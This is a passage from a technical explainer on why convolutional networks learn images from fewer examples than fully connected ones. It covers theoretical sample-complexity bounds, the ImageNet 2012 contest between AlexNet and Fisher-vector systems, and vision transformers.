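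$$\sum_i \delta_i (Ux_i)^\top = \Delta U^\top$$

After one step of size $\eta$, the first network has weights $A-\eta\Delta$ and the second has $(A-\eta\Delta)U^\top$. The second network's weights still equal the first's times $U^\top$, so by the same reasoning this holds after every later step. After training, the second network therefore produces the same output for each rotated test picture as the first does for the original.

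If the entries of $A$ are independent draws from the same bell curve centered on zero, a common way to start training, then $AU^\top$ has exactly the same distribution as $A$, so the starting weights $AU^\top$ need no special arrangement. The argument also holds with momentum, changing learning rates and the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights. It applies to networks of any depth and width because only the first layer reads the input. Reordering the pixels is one particular orthogonal transformation, which is why it made no difference to the fully connected network in the Fashion-MNIST experiment.

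Convolutional networks lack this symmetry. If $A$ consists of copies of one small kernel, $AU^\top$ usually does not, so no convolutional network can start from the rotated weights. For a fully connected network, a training set large enough for one task must also be large enough for every rotated version of it. Proving that the whole family of rotated tasks is hard to learn therefore proves that the original task is hard for this network, even if its rule looks simple to a person.

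### One bright pixel

In Li and colleagues' warm-up example, every picture has $d$ pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1. The position and sign of that pixel are each chosen uniformly at random, and the label is its sign.

Adding up all the pixels gives the right answer, so a fully connected network could solve the task with a single unit whose weights are all 1. A convolutional network that applies a one-pixel kernel and sums the results over all positions has only one weight to learn, and one example determines its sign.

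If a fully connected network trains on $n < d/2$ examples, it will be wrong at least a quarter of the time, as the following steps show.

1. The $n$ examples contain at most $n$ different bright pixels. More than half of all pixels are therefore zero throughout training, and a new picture has its bright pixel among them with a probability above 1/2.
2. Let $j$ be one of these unseen pixels, and let $R$ be the reflection that reverses the sign of pixel $j$ and leaves the others alone. $R$ is an orthogonal transformation. It doesn't change a single training example, because they are all zero at $j$.
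3. By the symmetry, a network trained on reflected examples answers a reflected picture as the original network answers the original picture, up to the randomness of the starting weights. Here the reflected training set is the same training set. So the network has the same probability, say $q$, of answering "+" whether pixel $j$ is +1 or −1.
4. Those two pictures are equally common and have opposite labels. The network is wrong with probability $1-q$ on one and $q$ on the other, which averages to 1/2.
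5. The total error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Li and colleagues use the same idea but express steps 2 and 3 through inner products between the new picture and the training pictures. In a classifier with a single linear unit, for example, gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. The weight for an unseen pixel therefore keeps its random starting value, and the classifier's answer is no better than chance.

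Accounting for repeated pixels gives a slightly sharper bound. A given pixel is absent from $n$ random examples with probability $(1-1/d)^n$, so the average error is at least half of that. With 100 pixels, the average error is at least 31% after 49 examples, and reducing it to 5% takes about 230. With 10,000 pixels, reducing it to 5% takes about 23,000 examples, while the convolutional network needs only one example for either image size.

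### Two sums of squares

The gap in the warm-up grows in proportion to $d$. For their main theorem, Li and colleagues constructed a task with a gap of order $d^2$. The input has $2d$ pixels with independent Gaussian values, and the label says which half has the larger sum of squares:

$$y=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } x_1^2+\dots+x_d^2 \;>\; x_{d+1}^2+\dots+x_{2d}^2\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

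Any training procedure with the rotation symmetry needs at least on the order of $d^2$ examples to get below a certain fixed error. A suitable two-layer convolutional network reaches an error of $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, from a number of examples of the order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

This expression doesn't contain $d$, so the size of the picture is irrelevant.

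The $d^2$ comes from counting rotations. If $a$ and $b$ are the two halves of the input, a 45-degree rotation of each pair $(a_i,b_i)$ turns the difference $a_i^2-b_i^2$ into the product $2a_ib_i$, apart from its sign. So one rotated version of the task is to find the sign of $\sum_i a_ib_i$, and rotating $b$ by any orthogonal matrix $U$ gives another, the sign of $a^\top Ub$. Gaussian inputs have the same distribution after every rotation, so the inputs alone contain no information about $U$. It has to come from the labels, which provide at most one bit each. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free angles, which is 4,950 for $d=100$. Specifying them all to a given precision takes a number of bits proportional to $d^2$, and so at least that many labels.

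Earlier work by Andrew Ng used rotations to find a hard task for one training algorithm at a time, so a different learning rate or penalty might have made the same task easy. Li and colleagues' fixed Gaussian task is hard for every algorithm with the rotational symmetry, so changing these settings doesn't make it easy as long as the algorithm keeps that symmetry.

This comparison strongly favors the convolutional network. Its pooling regions match the halves that define the label, so it can square each pixel, add up the squares in each half, and learn only the weights of the two sums. In a less favorable version of the task, every squared pixel has its own unknown coefficient. The convolutional network then needs on the order of $d$ examples, apart from factors that depend on the desired accuracy, while the fully connected network still needs on the order of $d^2$. The convolutional network's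 advantage therefore falls from a factor of $d^2$ to a factor of $d$.

Li and colleagues also ran a version of the task on 32×32 colour images, where the label indicates whether the first colour channel has a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones, even when the fully connected layers had 10,000 units, both on Gaussian noise and on CIFAR-10 photographs. Fully connected networks therefore still have difficulty with this task on real images, although the label is unrelated to what the photographs show.

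The general rotation argument fails for Adam and AdaGrad, two widely used methods that scale each weight's step separately. With these methods, a fully connected network still learns equally well if the pixels are reordered or their signs are reversed. The one-pixel proof uses only the sign reversal, so it covers both methods. For reordered pixels, Li and colleagues give a separate task that is a little closer to vision. The input is a row of $d$ pixels, all black except two white ones, and the network must determine whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reduce its error to 25%. A two-layer convolutional network can learn the rule perfectly, with probability $1-\delta$, from $\log_2(1/\delta)+2$ examples. For a probability of 99%, that is nine examples, regardless of the row's length.

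### A signal hidden in one of many patches

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, object that comparing two halves of an input is unlike ordinary image recognition. In a photograph of a cat, the label depends on a local pattern that can be almost anywhere, and the background doesn't matter. They built a task with those properties and used it to separate the effect of locality from that of weight sharing.

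Each picture consists of $k$ patches with $d$ pixels each. A fixed pattern $w^*$ of norm 1, unknown to the learner, appears in one randomly chosen patch, either unchanged or with all its signs reversed. The label indicates whether the signs are reversed. Every pixel also has Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

A rough calculation explains most of the bounds. Suppose we know which patch contains the signal in each example. Multiplying each example by its label gives the pattern the same sign throughout, so averaging $n$ examples leaves noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each pixel. The total squared error over $d$ pixels is then $\sigma^2d/n$. This must be small compared with 1, the squared length of the pattern, so $n$ must be of the order $\sigma^2d$.

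A convolutional network can use all the examples to learn one kernel. In a locally connected network, each patch has its own kernel, which learns only from the $n/k$ examples with the signal in that patch, so the network needs $k$ times as many examples. A fully connected network also has only $n/k$ examples for each position. Because of the rotation symmetry, the signal for each position could point in any direction in the full space of $kd$ pixels, so the network must estimate $kd$ numbers from those $n/k$ examples. This multiplies the number of examples needed by $k$ again.

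Lahoti and colleagues proved these lower bounds for the locally connected and fully connected networks. Their upper bounds come from a training method with two gradient steps. The first step turns each kernel slightly towards the pattern. A threshold can then suppress most patches that contain only noise, and the second step learns from the patches that remain. The convolutional upper bound has $k+d$ where the rough calculation has $d$, because in the real task the network isn't told which patch contains the pattern. They attribute the extra $k$ to their analysis of gradient descent, but suggest that efficient algorithms may actually need it.

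The table gives orders of magnitude for 100 patches of 25 pixels each, such as a 50×50 picture cut into 5×5 squares. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Network | Bound on the number of examples | For $k=100$, $d=25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | At most $\sigma^2(k+d)$ | $125\,\sigma^2$ |
| Locally connected | At least $\sigma^2kd$ | $2{,}500\,\sigma^2$ |
| Locally connected | At most $\sigma^2k(k+d)$ | $12{,}500\,\sigma^2$ |
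| Fully connected | At least $\sigma^2k^2d$ | $250{,}000\,\sigma^2$ |

Comparing the lower bound for one network with the upper bound for the next gives the proven gap between them. At this size, weight sharing cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 20, and locality cuts it by at least another factor of 20.

Every row has the same noise factor $\sigma^2$, so doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the number of examples required in each row and leaves the ratios between rows unchanged. Noisier pixels therefore increase both the number of examples that a convolutional network saves and the number it still needs.

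These figures show how the requirements grow, but they aren't suitable for planning a dataset. The formal theorems assume that $\sigma$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{k}$. For 100 patches, this limits $\sigma^2$ to about 0.01, which reduces the fully connected figure to 2,500. The formal upper bound for the locally connected network is also never below $80k\ln(kd)$, which is about 63,000 here. The theorems therefore prove that a gap between those two networks appears as the patches get larger, but not that it exists for patches as small as 25 pixels.

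### Shared kernels or shifted copies

People who know that position doesn't matter can also put that knowledge into the training data by adding shifted copies of every example. *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (Waber, Piccolo and colleagues, 2026) compares this with weight sharing. The output in its task is a sum of $r$ terms, one for each shifted version of a hidden pattern. The pattern can span the whole input of $d$ numbers, so locality plays no part.

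They measured how many examples gradient descent needs before at least one unit has a fixed correlation with some version of the pattern. This is an early stage of learning, but from random weights it can take a long time to reach. Apart from logarithms, the results are

$$n_{\text{shared}}\sim d^{\,p-1},\qquad n_{\text{copies}}\sim d^{\,p-1},\qquad n_{\text{neither}}\sim r\,d^{\,p-1}$$

where $p$ is 3 or more and depends on the nonlinear function in the task. A larger $p$ means a weaker signal at the start of training. Waber and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds, so the factor $r$ is a real cost for this training method. With 50 shifted versions, a network without sharing or copies needs about 50 times as many examples.

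The copies work because averaging the gradient over all $r$ shifts of an example makes each step less random without changing its expected direction, so the steps can be larger. This takes more computation, since every example has to go through the network $r$ times.

In this setting, a network with weight sharing needs no fewer examples than one without it that trains on every possible shift of each example. Shifted copies may also have affected LeCun's 1989 comparison, since all five networks (Net-1 to Net-5) trained on shifted drawings. But his training set did not include every possible shift, and the theorem only covers training sets that do.

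### Correlated positions and noisy labels

The proofs so far treat noise or pixel values at different positions as independent, which they rarely are in real images. Mori and Weber varied the correlation between positions, using inputs with $P$ positions, $D$ features at each, and the same correlation $c$ between every pair.

Without correlation, weight sharing speeds up learning exactly $P$-fold in the limit of large $D$, as the first section described. The other theorems give only orders of magnitude, with unknown constants. Simulations with 1,000 features per position already agreed with the exact result.

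The relation did not hold at a correlation of 0.5. In a simulation with four positions and no label noise, the locally connected network needed fewer examples to learn than the convolutional one at the same learning rate.

Noisy labels add a second effect. Here the target is a number, and label noise means a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to it, which is a milder problem than a wrong class name on a photograph. Every noisy target pushes the weights slightly off course. If the learning rate $\eta$ stays constant, these pushes never die out, and the error settles at a floor above zero. For small learning rates, Mori and Weber derived the floors

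$$\varepsilon_{\text{unshared}}=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\pi}\,\frac{P}{\sqrt{1+2T}}$$

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shared}}=\varepsilon_{\text{unshared}}+\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c\,P(P-1)}{\sqrt{(1+T+cT)(1+T-cT)}}$$

where $T$ measures the size of the teacher's weights. Setting $P=4$, $c=0.5$ and $T=1$ gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{unshared}}=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\pi}\cdot 2.31\approx 0.74\,\eta\sigma^2$$

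$$\varepsilon_{\text{shared}}=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{\pi}\,(2.31+3.10)\approx 1.72\,\eta\sigma^2$$

At the same learning rate, sharing the kernel raises the error floor by a factor of about 2.3.

The extra term arises because a shared kernel has the same error at every position, so when the inputs at two positions are similar, the output errors are similar too and add up. In a locally connected network, each position has its own kernel with its own accidental error, so the errors partly cancel in the sum. If four errors each have variance $v$ and are independent, their sum has variance $4v$. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the variance is $4v+12\times0.5v=10v$, or 2.5 times as much. The network's nonlinearity reduces this ratio to 2.3. In simulations with a different nonlinearity, a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero, the shared floor again rose with the correlation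 while the unshared floor stayed flat.

However, equal learning rates do not give a fair comparison of the two networks. A shared kernel receives more corrections, so it can make good progress with smaller steps, which lower its error floor. In the example above, the convolutional network needs a learning rate about 43% of the locally connected network's to have the same floor. Mori and Weber therefore gave each network the constant rate that minimised its error for a given length of training. They solved their equations numerically and found that the locally connected network was better after short training with correlated positions, and the convolutional network was better after long training.

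The changeover can come fairly early in training. Mori and Weber also give an approximate formula for it, which agreed well with the numerical results. For four positions, a kernel covering one position, $T=\sigma=1$, and a correlation of 0.5, the formula puts the changeover at roughly two examples per feature, or about 2,000 examples with 1,000 features per position. With fewer examples than that, a network in this model would do better without weight sharing.

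In this model, weight sharing can increase the error when examples are few or the learning rate is badly chosen, even though the teacher is convolutional and so the assumption behind weight sharing is exactly right for the task.

### How much comes from locality

In some constructed settings, nearly all of the advantage over a fully connected network comes from locality.

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, studied how quickly the error falls as the number of examples $n$ grows. For a general function of $d$ variables, the error can fall as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many examples. This is the curse of dimensionality. Favero and colleagues considered functions that are sums of contributions from small patches, and a learner that assumes patches of size $s$, at least as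 large as the true ones. They found

$$\varepsilon\sim n^{-\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{\alpha_t}{s}$$

where $\alpha_t$ measures the smoothness of the function, within certain limits. The number of pixels does not appear. With $\alpha_t=1$ and patches of size 5, halving the error takes 32 times as many examples. A learner that treats an input of 25 pixels as one big patch, as a fully connected network does, would need about 34 million times as many.

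Building in shift invariance did not change $\beta$. This is compatible with the savings from weight sharing that Lahoti and colleagues proved, because sharing can divide the number of examples needed by the number of positions without changing how fast the error falls as examples are added. For images of a fixed size, sharing then saves a constant factor in examples, whereas locality changes the rate at which the error falls.

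Favero and colleagues derived the exponent with partly heuristic methods from physics and confirmed it in numerical experiments. They also proved a similar result for a slightly different form of the method, under an extra assumption about the data. More important for learned features, they analysed kernel regression, in which the features stay fixed and training only combines them. (A kernel here is a measure of similarity between inputs, not a small array of weights.) Kernel regression corresponds to very wide networks whose first-layer weights hardly move.

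The effect of choosing too large a window depends on whether the features can change. In kernel regression, the exponent depends on the learner's patch size even when the true patches are smaller, because the method cannot learn which pixels are irrelevant. Mori and Weber's convolutional network trains its kernel, so too large a window increases the number of examples it needs by much less. It recovered the teacher from a number of examples proportional to $D$ with the correct kernel size, and proportional to $D\log D$ with a larger one. The larger kernel can fit the pattern at several offsets, and training stalls between them until a small random imbalance in the starting weights has grown enough to favour one.

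Malach and Shalev-Shwartz studied how locality affects the computation needed for learning. Their inputs are strings of $n$ bits, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on $k$ consecutive bits at a fixed but unknown position. A hard case is the product of those bits, since changing any one of them reverses the label. When $k$ grows like $\log n$, gradient descent on a convolutional network learns the task in time polynomial in $n$. On a fully connected network, gradient descent stalls at the start unless the network's size grows faster than any polynomial in $n$.

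There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose ten bits from a 1,024-bit input, but only 1,015 of them are consecutive runs. When the label depends on a pattern in one such run, a fully connected network has trouble finding it. Its random starting weights are not biased towards any arrangement of bits, so the correct set gets no larger share of the gradient than any other set of ten, and that share is too small to be useful. A convolutional network processes only consecutive runs. Given enough random kernels, some will respond to each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit patterns, and training mainly has to combine their outputs.

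A locally connected network learns this task as well as a convolutional one does, so weight sharing contributes nothing here. This is partly because the task always puts the relevant bits in the same place, so what a kernel learns elsewhere doesn't help. Lahoti and colleagues object that the argument establishes no minimum number of examples for fully connected networks, because it relies on the gradient being too small for a computer with finite precision to use.

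### Known patterns and real pictures

All these theorems compare networks with other networks, not with classifiers that use hand-designed features, so they don't show when learned features are better than designed ones. In the patch task, for example, a designer who already knew the pattern $w^*$ could write it into the program as a fixed kernel and would need no examples to learn it. Real designers have partial knowledge, such as knowing that edges matter.

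The averaging calculation can be extended to such a designer. Suppose again that the patch with the signal is marked, and let $b^2$ be the squared distance between the designer's kernel and the true pattern. The learned kernel has a squared error of about $\sigma^2d/n$, so it becomes the better of the two when

$$n>\frac{\sigma^2d}{b^2}$$

With 25 pixels and $\sigma=1$, a fairly good designer's guess with $b^2=0.1$ has a lower error than the learned kernel until about 250 examples, and a poor one with $b^2=0.5$ only until about 50. This is a rough estimate, not a theorem, but it correctly reflects that the learned kernel's error shrinks with more data and grows with noise, while the designer's error stays the same. Only experiments can determine how large $b$ is for edge histograms on photographs or any other real feature.

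The artificial setups limit the conclusions in other ways. In the patch task, the signal moves only by whole patches, which line up exactly with the network's windows. Mori and Weber make all positions equally correlated, although in photographs correlation fades with distance. Their training also never uses an example twice, so it cannot overfit in the ordinary way. Most of the networks have one hidden layer, so they barely test hierarchy, the third assumption of convolutional networks.

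The lower bounds for fully connected networks also depend on random starting weights that favour no direction. A fully connected network pretrained on other pictures starts with weights that favour some directions, so the rotation argument no longer proves that it needs many examples.

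## ImageNet 2012: a million photographs

In the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, six teams trained classifiers on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs. Five teams used features that people had designed, and the sixth used a convolutional network, so the contest compared the two approaches on real pictures and far more data than the digit experiments had. The photographs came from the web, and paid online workers had sorted them into 1,000 classes, with roughly 1,000 training pictures in each. A program could name five classes for each test picture, and its top-5 error is the share of test pictures whose correct class was not among the five.

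The table gives each team's best entry from the official ImageNet results, plus the Toronto entry that used only the supplied pictures.

| Team | Features | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto, with extra training pictures | Learned | 15.3% |
| Toronto, supplied pictures only | Learned | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | Designed | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Designed | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | Designed | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | Designed | 29.6% |
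| LEAR-XRCE | Designed | 34.5% |

### The system that AlexNet beat

The other five teams all built on the same method, which the Oxford team described in most detail. They first took small patches from all over the photograph, at several scales, and described each with SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform). SIFT divides a patch into a 4×4 grid of cells and makes a histogram of edge directions in each cell, much like the one in the first section. With eight directions per cell, a patch becomes 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. The team described the colours of each patch separately and added the patch's coordinates to both descriptions.

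The next step turns all these patch descriptions, or descriptors, into a single list of fixed length, the Fisher vector. It records how a photograph's descriptors differ from typical ones. The team fitted 1,024 overlapping bell-shaped clusters to a large sample of descriptors. Cluster $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\sigma_k$ and a share $w_k$ of all descriptors. For a photograph with descriptors $x_1,\dots,x_T$, let $\gamma_t(k)$ be the degree to which $x_t$ belongs to cluster $k$. The Fisher vector contains two quantities for every cluster:

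$$m_k=\frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}}\sum_{t}\gamma_t(k)\,\frac{x_t-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad s_k=\frac{1}{T\sqrt{2w_k}}\sum_{t}\gamma_t(k)\left[\left(\frac{x_t-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2-1\right]$$

The first measures how far and in which direction the descriptors lie from the cluster's centre. The second measures whether they are more or less spread out than usual.

Suppose each descriptor is a single number, and there are two equally common clusters, centred on 0 and 10, each with a spread of 1. For a photograph with descriptors 1, 2, 9 and 10, the formulas give $m=(1.06,\,-0.35)$ and $s=(0.75,\,-0.25)$. The 1.06 means that the descriptors near 0 are higher than usual, and the −0.35 means that those near 10 are a little lower.

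Real descriptors contain many numbers, and each number has its own $m$ and $s$ in every cluster. Oxford's Fisher vectors had about 135,000 entries, which is 2 × 1,024 × 66. The 66 is probably the 64 numbers left after compressing the descriptor, plus the two coordinates. The team joined the SIFT and colour vectors and trained one linear classifier per class on the result.

| Step | What people chose | What came from data |
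|---|---|---|
| Describe patches | Sampling, cells, edge directions, colour statistics | Nothing |
| Shorten descriptors | How many numbers to keep | Which combinations to keep |
| Encode as a Fisher vector | The formula and the number of clusters | Centres, spreads and shares, without labels |
| Classify | A linear classifier for each class | Its weights, from labels |

Even this system therefore fitted some numbers to data, but the labels influenced only the last step and could not change the features.

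Work on the features still brought gains, but most were small. XRCE/INRIA cut its error from 33.4% to 27.1% by using about a million numbers per photograph instead of 64,000. The ISI team combined four kinds of descriptor, including one for texture and one for the layout of the whole scene. Its best way of combining the descriptors' scores was only half a percentage point better than adding them up. The best three of these teams finished within a percentage point of each other, so the method may have been near its limit on this dataset.

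### AlexNet

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton describe the Toronto network that became known as AlexNet, after Krizhevsky's first name. They scaled each photograph so that its shorter side had 256 pixels, cut out the central square and subtracted the average training image. The network otherwise received raw red, green and blue values. Its layer sizes give the following parameter counts.

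| Layer | Kernels or units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 kernels of 11×11×3 | 34,944 |
| 2 | 256 kernels of 5×5×48 | 307,456 |
| 3 | 384 kernels of 3×3×256 | 885,120 |
| 4 | 384 kernels of 3×3×192 | 663,936 |
| 5 | 256 kernels of 3×3×192 | 442,624 |
| 6 | 4,096 units, fully connected | 37,752,832 |
| 7 | 4,096 units, fully connected | 16,781,312 |
| 8 | 1,000 units, fully connected | 4,097,000 |
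| Total | | 60,965,224 |

The third number in each kernel size is the number of input maps the kernel covers. AlexNet has about a thousand times as many parameters as LeNet-5, but a similar share of them, only 4%, is in the convolutional layers.

Training took five to six days for 90 passes through the photographs, using two graphics processors with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The team split the network between the two processors, so some kernels take input from only half the maps in the layer below. They also replaced the traditional S-shaped nonlinearity with a rectifier. On CIFAR-10, a small network with rectifiers reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the S-shaped function.

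A single network had a top-5 error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five reduced it to 16.4%. Krizhevsky and colleagues reached the winning 15.3% by adding two more networks, first trained on about 15 million ImageNet pictures in 22,000 classes. The fairest comparison with the runner-up's 26.2% is 16.4%, since both entries combined several classifiers and neither figure depends on those extra pictures. The organisers found that AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, so the lead didn't come from a few easy classes.

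### What the layers learned

Krizhevsky and colleagues stressed in their contest workshop slides that every kernel started as random noise. After training, many of the 96 first-layer kernels responded to edges or stripes of a particular width and direction, and others to blobs of colour. The kernels on one graphics processor mostly ignored colour, while those on the other mostly responded to it. This split appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights. The Oxford team had made a similar division by hand, describing edges and colours separately.

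Later layers are harder to inspect because their kernels act on feature maps instead of pixels. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) therefore traced strong responses back to the input image. They trained a similar network, chose one strong response and set all the others in its layer to zero. They then worked back down through the layers, applying the same kernels in reverse and returning each pooled value to the position it came from. The result is an image of the structure that caused the response.

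In the second layer they found corners and combinations of edges and colours, and in the third, textures such as mesh and printed text. Maps in the fourth layer responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and maps in the fifth to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many positions. This is what the hierarchy assumption predicts. But each visualisation comes from only the nine strongest responses in the validation pictures, so it shows what activates a map most strongly and gives little information about its weaker responses.

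One fifth-layer feature map responded to grass in the background, whatever object stood in front of it. But covering parts of a picture with a grey square revealed that, in the few examples shown, the network relied mainly on objects, though not always on the one the label named. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the correct breed dropped sharply and the top prediction became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball.

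Zeiler and Fergus also used the visualisations to redesign AlexNet. They saw that its first layer had few kernels for medium-sized detail, and that moving the kernel four pixels at a time caused artefacts in the second layer. Using smaller kernels and moving them two pixels at a time reduced the top-5 error of a single network from 18.2% to 16.5%. People were still designing feature extractors, but they now chose settings such as kernel size and step length, and the network learned the kernels.

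To see which layers mattered, Zeiler and Fergus rebuilt the original AlexNet and retrained it from scratch without some of them.

| Layers removed | Top-1 training error | Top-1 validation error | Top-5 validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| 7 | 27.4% | 40.0% | 18.4% |
| 6 and 7 | 27.4% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| 3 and 4 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 22.1% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1% | 71.3% | 50.1% |

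Zeiler and Fergus call the increase in error from removing layers 6 and 7 slight, but it is more than half of the eight-point gap between a single AlexNet and the runner-up. Removing those layers eliminates about 80% of the parameters. Removing layers 3 and 4 eliminates less than 3% and raises the error almost as much, so the number of parameters is again a poor guide to how much layers contribute to accuracy. With all four layers removed, the network could not fit the training pictures. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that overall depth matters more than any particular part.

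The network without layers 6 and 7 fits the training pictures better than the full network but does worse on new pictures. A likely reason is that removing those layers also removed dropout, a safeguard against overfitting that no other layer used.

### Learned descriptors against SIFT

Programs also use SIFT to find the same physical point in two pictures, for example to reconstruct a building from tourist photographs. A network that has learned to give all dogs the same label might well discard the details needed to match points. Fischer, Dosovitskiy and Brox expected this when they compared SIFT with network features in *Descriptor Matching with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014).

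Fischer and colleagues took 16 photographs and altered each to varying degrees by rotation, zoom, perspective, bending, lighting or blur. This gave 400 pairs of pictures. A standard detector picked out distinctive regions, each method described them, and the program matched the most similar descriptions. They tested features from a network with AlexNet's design trained on ImageNet, and from a smaller network trained without human labels. To train the smaller one, they treated each of 16,000 image patches as its own class and made 150 altered copies of each.

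Both networks clearly beat SIFT on every alteration except blur, usually by as much as SIFT beat plain pixel values. The ImageNet network had trouble with blur. The smaller network, whose training copies included blurred patches, did slightly better than SIFT on it. Average results were similar on a standard set of 48 real photographs, although SIFT beat the ImageNet network on blur and compression.

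The smaller network had an advantage, since its training copies were rotated, rescaled and blurred much like the test pictures. Fischer and colleagues also chose the patch size and network layer using the same 400 pairs on which they reported results. But they tuned SIFT's patch size in the same way, and the ImageNet network was not trained for matching. SIFT's remaining advantage was speed. It took 3 milliseconds per patch on an ordinary processor, compared with 11 for the ImageNet network and 38 for the smaller one.

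### What caused the win

Every team had the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain AlexNet's lead. AlexNet's training could use them to adjust every layer, whereas the Fisher vector systems could use them only to train the classifier. AlexNet's lead also depended on the large number of labelled photographs. The same kind of network does badly when trained from scratch on a few thousand, as the next section describes.

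Even 1.2 million labels were not enough on their own to prevent overfitting. Choosing one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits of information, so the labels supply roughly 12 million bits to set 61 million parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in their slides that the network "overfits a lot", and they used two main remedies.

The first way they reduced overfitting was to alter copies of the training pictures. They cut random 224×224 squares out of the 256×256 pictures and mirrored half of them, which multiplied the number of possible training pictures by 2,048. Without this, they would have had to use a much smaller network. They also varied the colour and brightness of the lighting, which cut top-1 error (the error when only the first guess counts) by over one percentage point.

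The second was dropout. For each training picture, it sets the output of each unit in layers 6 and 7 to zero with a probability of one half. A unit therefore can't rely on any particular other unit being present. Dropout roughly doubled the training time, but the network overfitted substantially without it.

Graphics processors made the experiment practical. They allow a larger network, though they have no direct effect on how well a given network generalises. The network trained on two processors had a top-5 error 1.2 percentage points lower than one trained on a single processor with half as many kernels in each convolutional layer. Several smaller choices also helped.

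| Change | Reduction in top-1 error | Reduction in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many kernels, on two processors | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Scaling responses relative to neighbouring maps | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling regions | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The figures are percentage points from separate comparisons, partly on the 2010 images, so adding them up would be misleading. No single change comes close to explaining the ten-point lead.

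The convolutional architecture's contribution is the hardest to measure, because the contest had no fully connected network of comparable size. Connecting every first-layer unit to the whole picture would have taken about 38 billion weights, or some 150 gigabytes of memory, so nobody could have trained such a network on this hardware. Researchers later improved Fisher vectors significantly by stacking them in several layers, which suggests that part of AlexNet's lead came from its depth rather than from learning the features.

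Much of this was still designed by hand, though the knowledge built into it was more general than that in SIFT. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the kernel sizes, strides and pooling regions. They also decided that mirroring a photograph doesn't change its class, which is true of a dog but not of most letters. They used a validation set to choose the four constants for scaling responses relative to neighbouring feature maps, and they lowered the learning rate by hand whenever progress stopped. Dropout, by contrast, contains no knowledge about pictures and in principle works equally well on other data.

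### Vision transformers and the amount of data

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that convolutional networks make "strong and mostly correct assumptions" about images, which compensate for missing data. They added that the best possible performance of these networks was probably slightly worse than that of a network without these assumptions. If so, a network with weaker assumptions should catch up once it has enough pictures.

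Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested this with the vision transformer. It adapts a design from language processing and treats a picture like a sentence, with patches in place of words. A 224×224 picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. The network multiplies each patch's 768 colour values by one shared matrix and adds a learned code for the patch's position. Each layer then computes three lists of numbers for every patch, a query, a key and a value, and combines them by attention:

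$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right),\qquad \text{output}=AV$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the patches' queries, keys and values, and $D$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^\top$ measures how well each patch's query fits every other patch's key, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If a patch's scores for three patches are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so its output is mostly the first patch's value.

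A kernel applies fixed weights to fixed neighbours, whereas attention weights depend on the content of the patches and can connect opposite corners of the picture in the first layer. The position codes initially contain no information about which patches are neighbours. As in a convolution, every patch goes through the same matrices, but the model has to learn locality beyond the single patch during training.

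Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained transformers on three image collections and then trained them further on ImageNet. The largest collection, JFT-300M, belongs to Google. The table shows ImageNet accuracy.

| Pretraining pictures | Base (86 million parameters) | Large (307 million) | Huge (632 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.9% | 76.5% | not reported |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k) | 84.0% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
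| 303 million (JFT-300M) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 88.0% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the large transformer did worse than the base one, and large convolutional networks beat both. With 303 million pictures, the order reversed. In a second experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on random subsets of JFT-300M with the same settings. With 9 million pictures, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed, but with 90 million or more it did better. On the full collection, transformers needed about a quarter to half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

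The transformers also learned some of the locality that convolution builds in. Position codes of nearby patches became similar, and some attention units in the early layers gave most of their weight to a patch's close surroundings, while others drew on the whole picture. Locality was evidently useful, but with enough data the network could learn it from the images.

### Better training and newer convolutional networks

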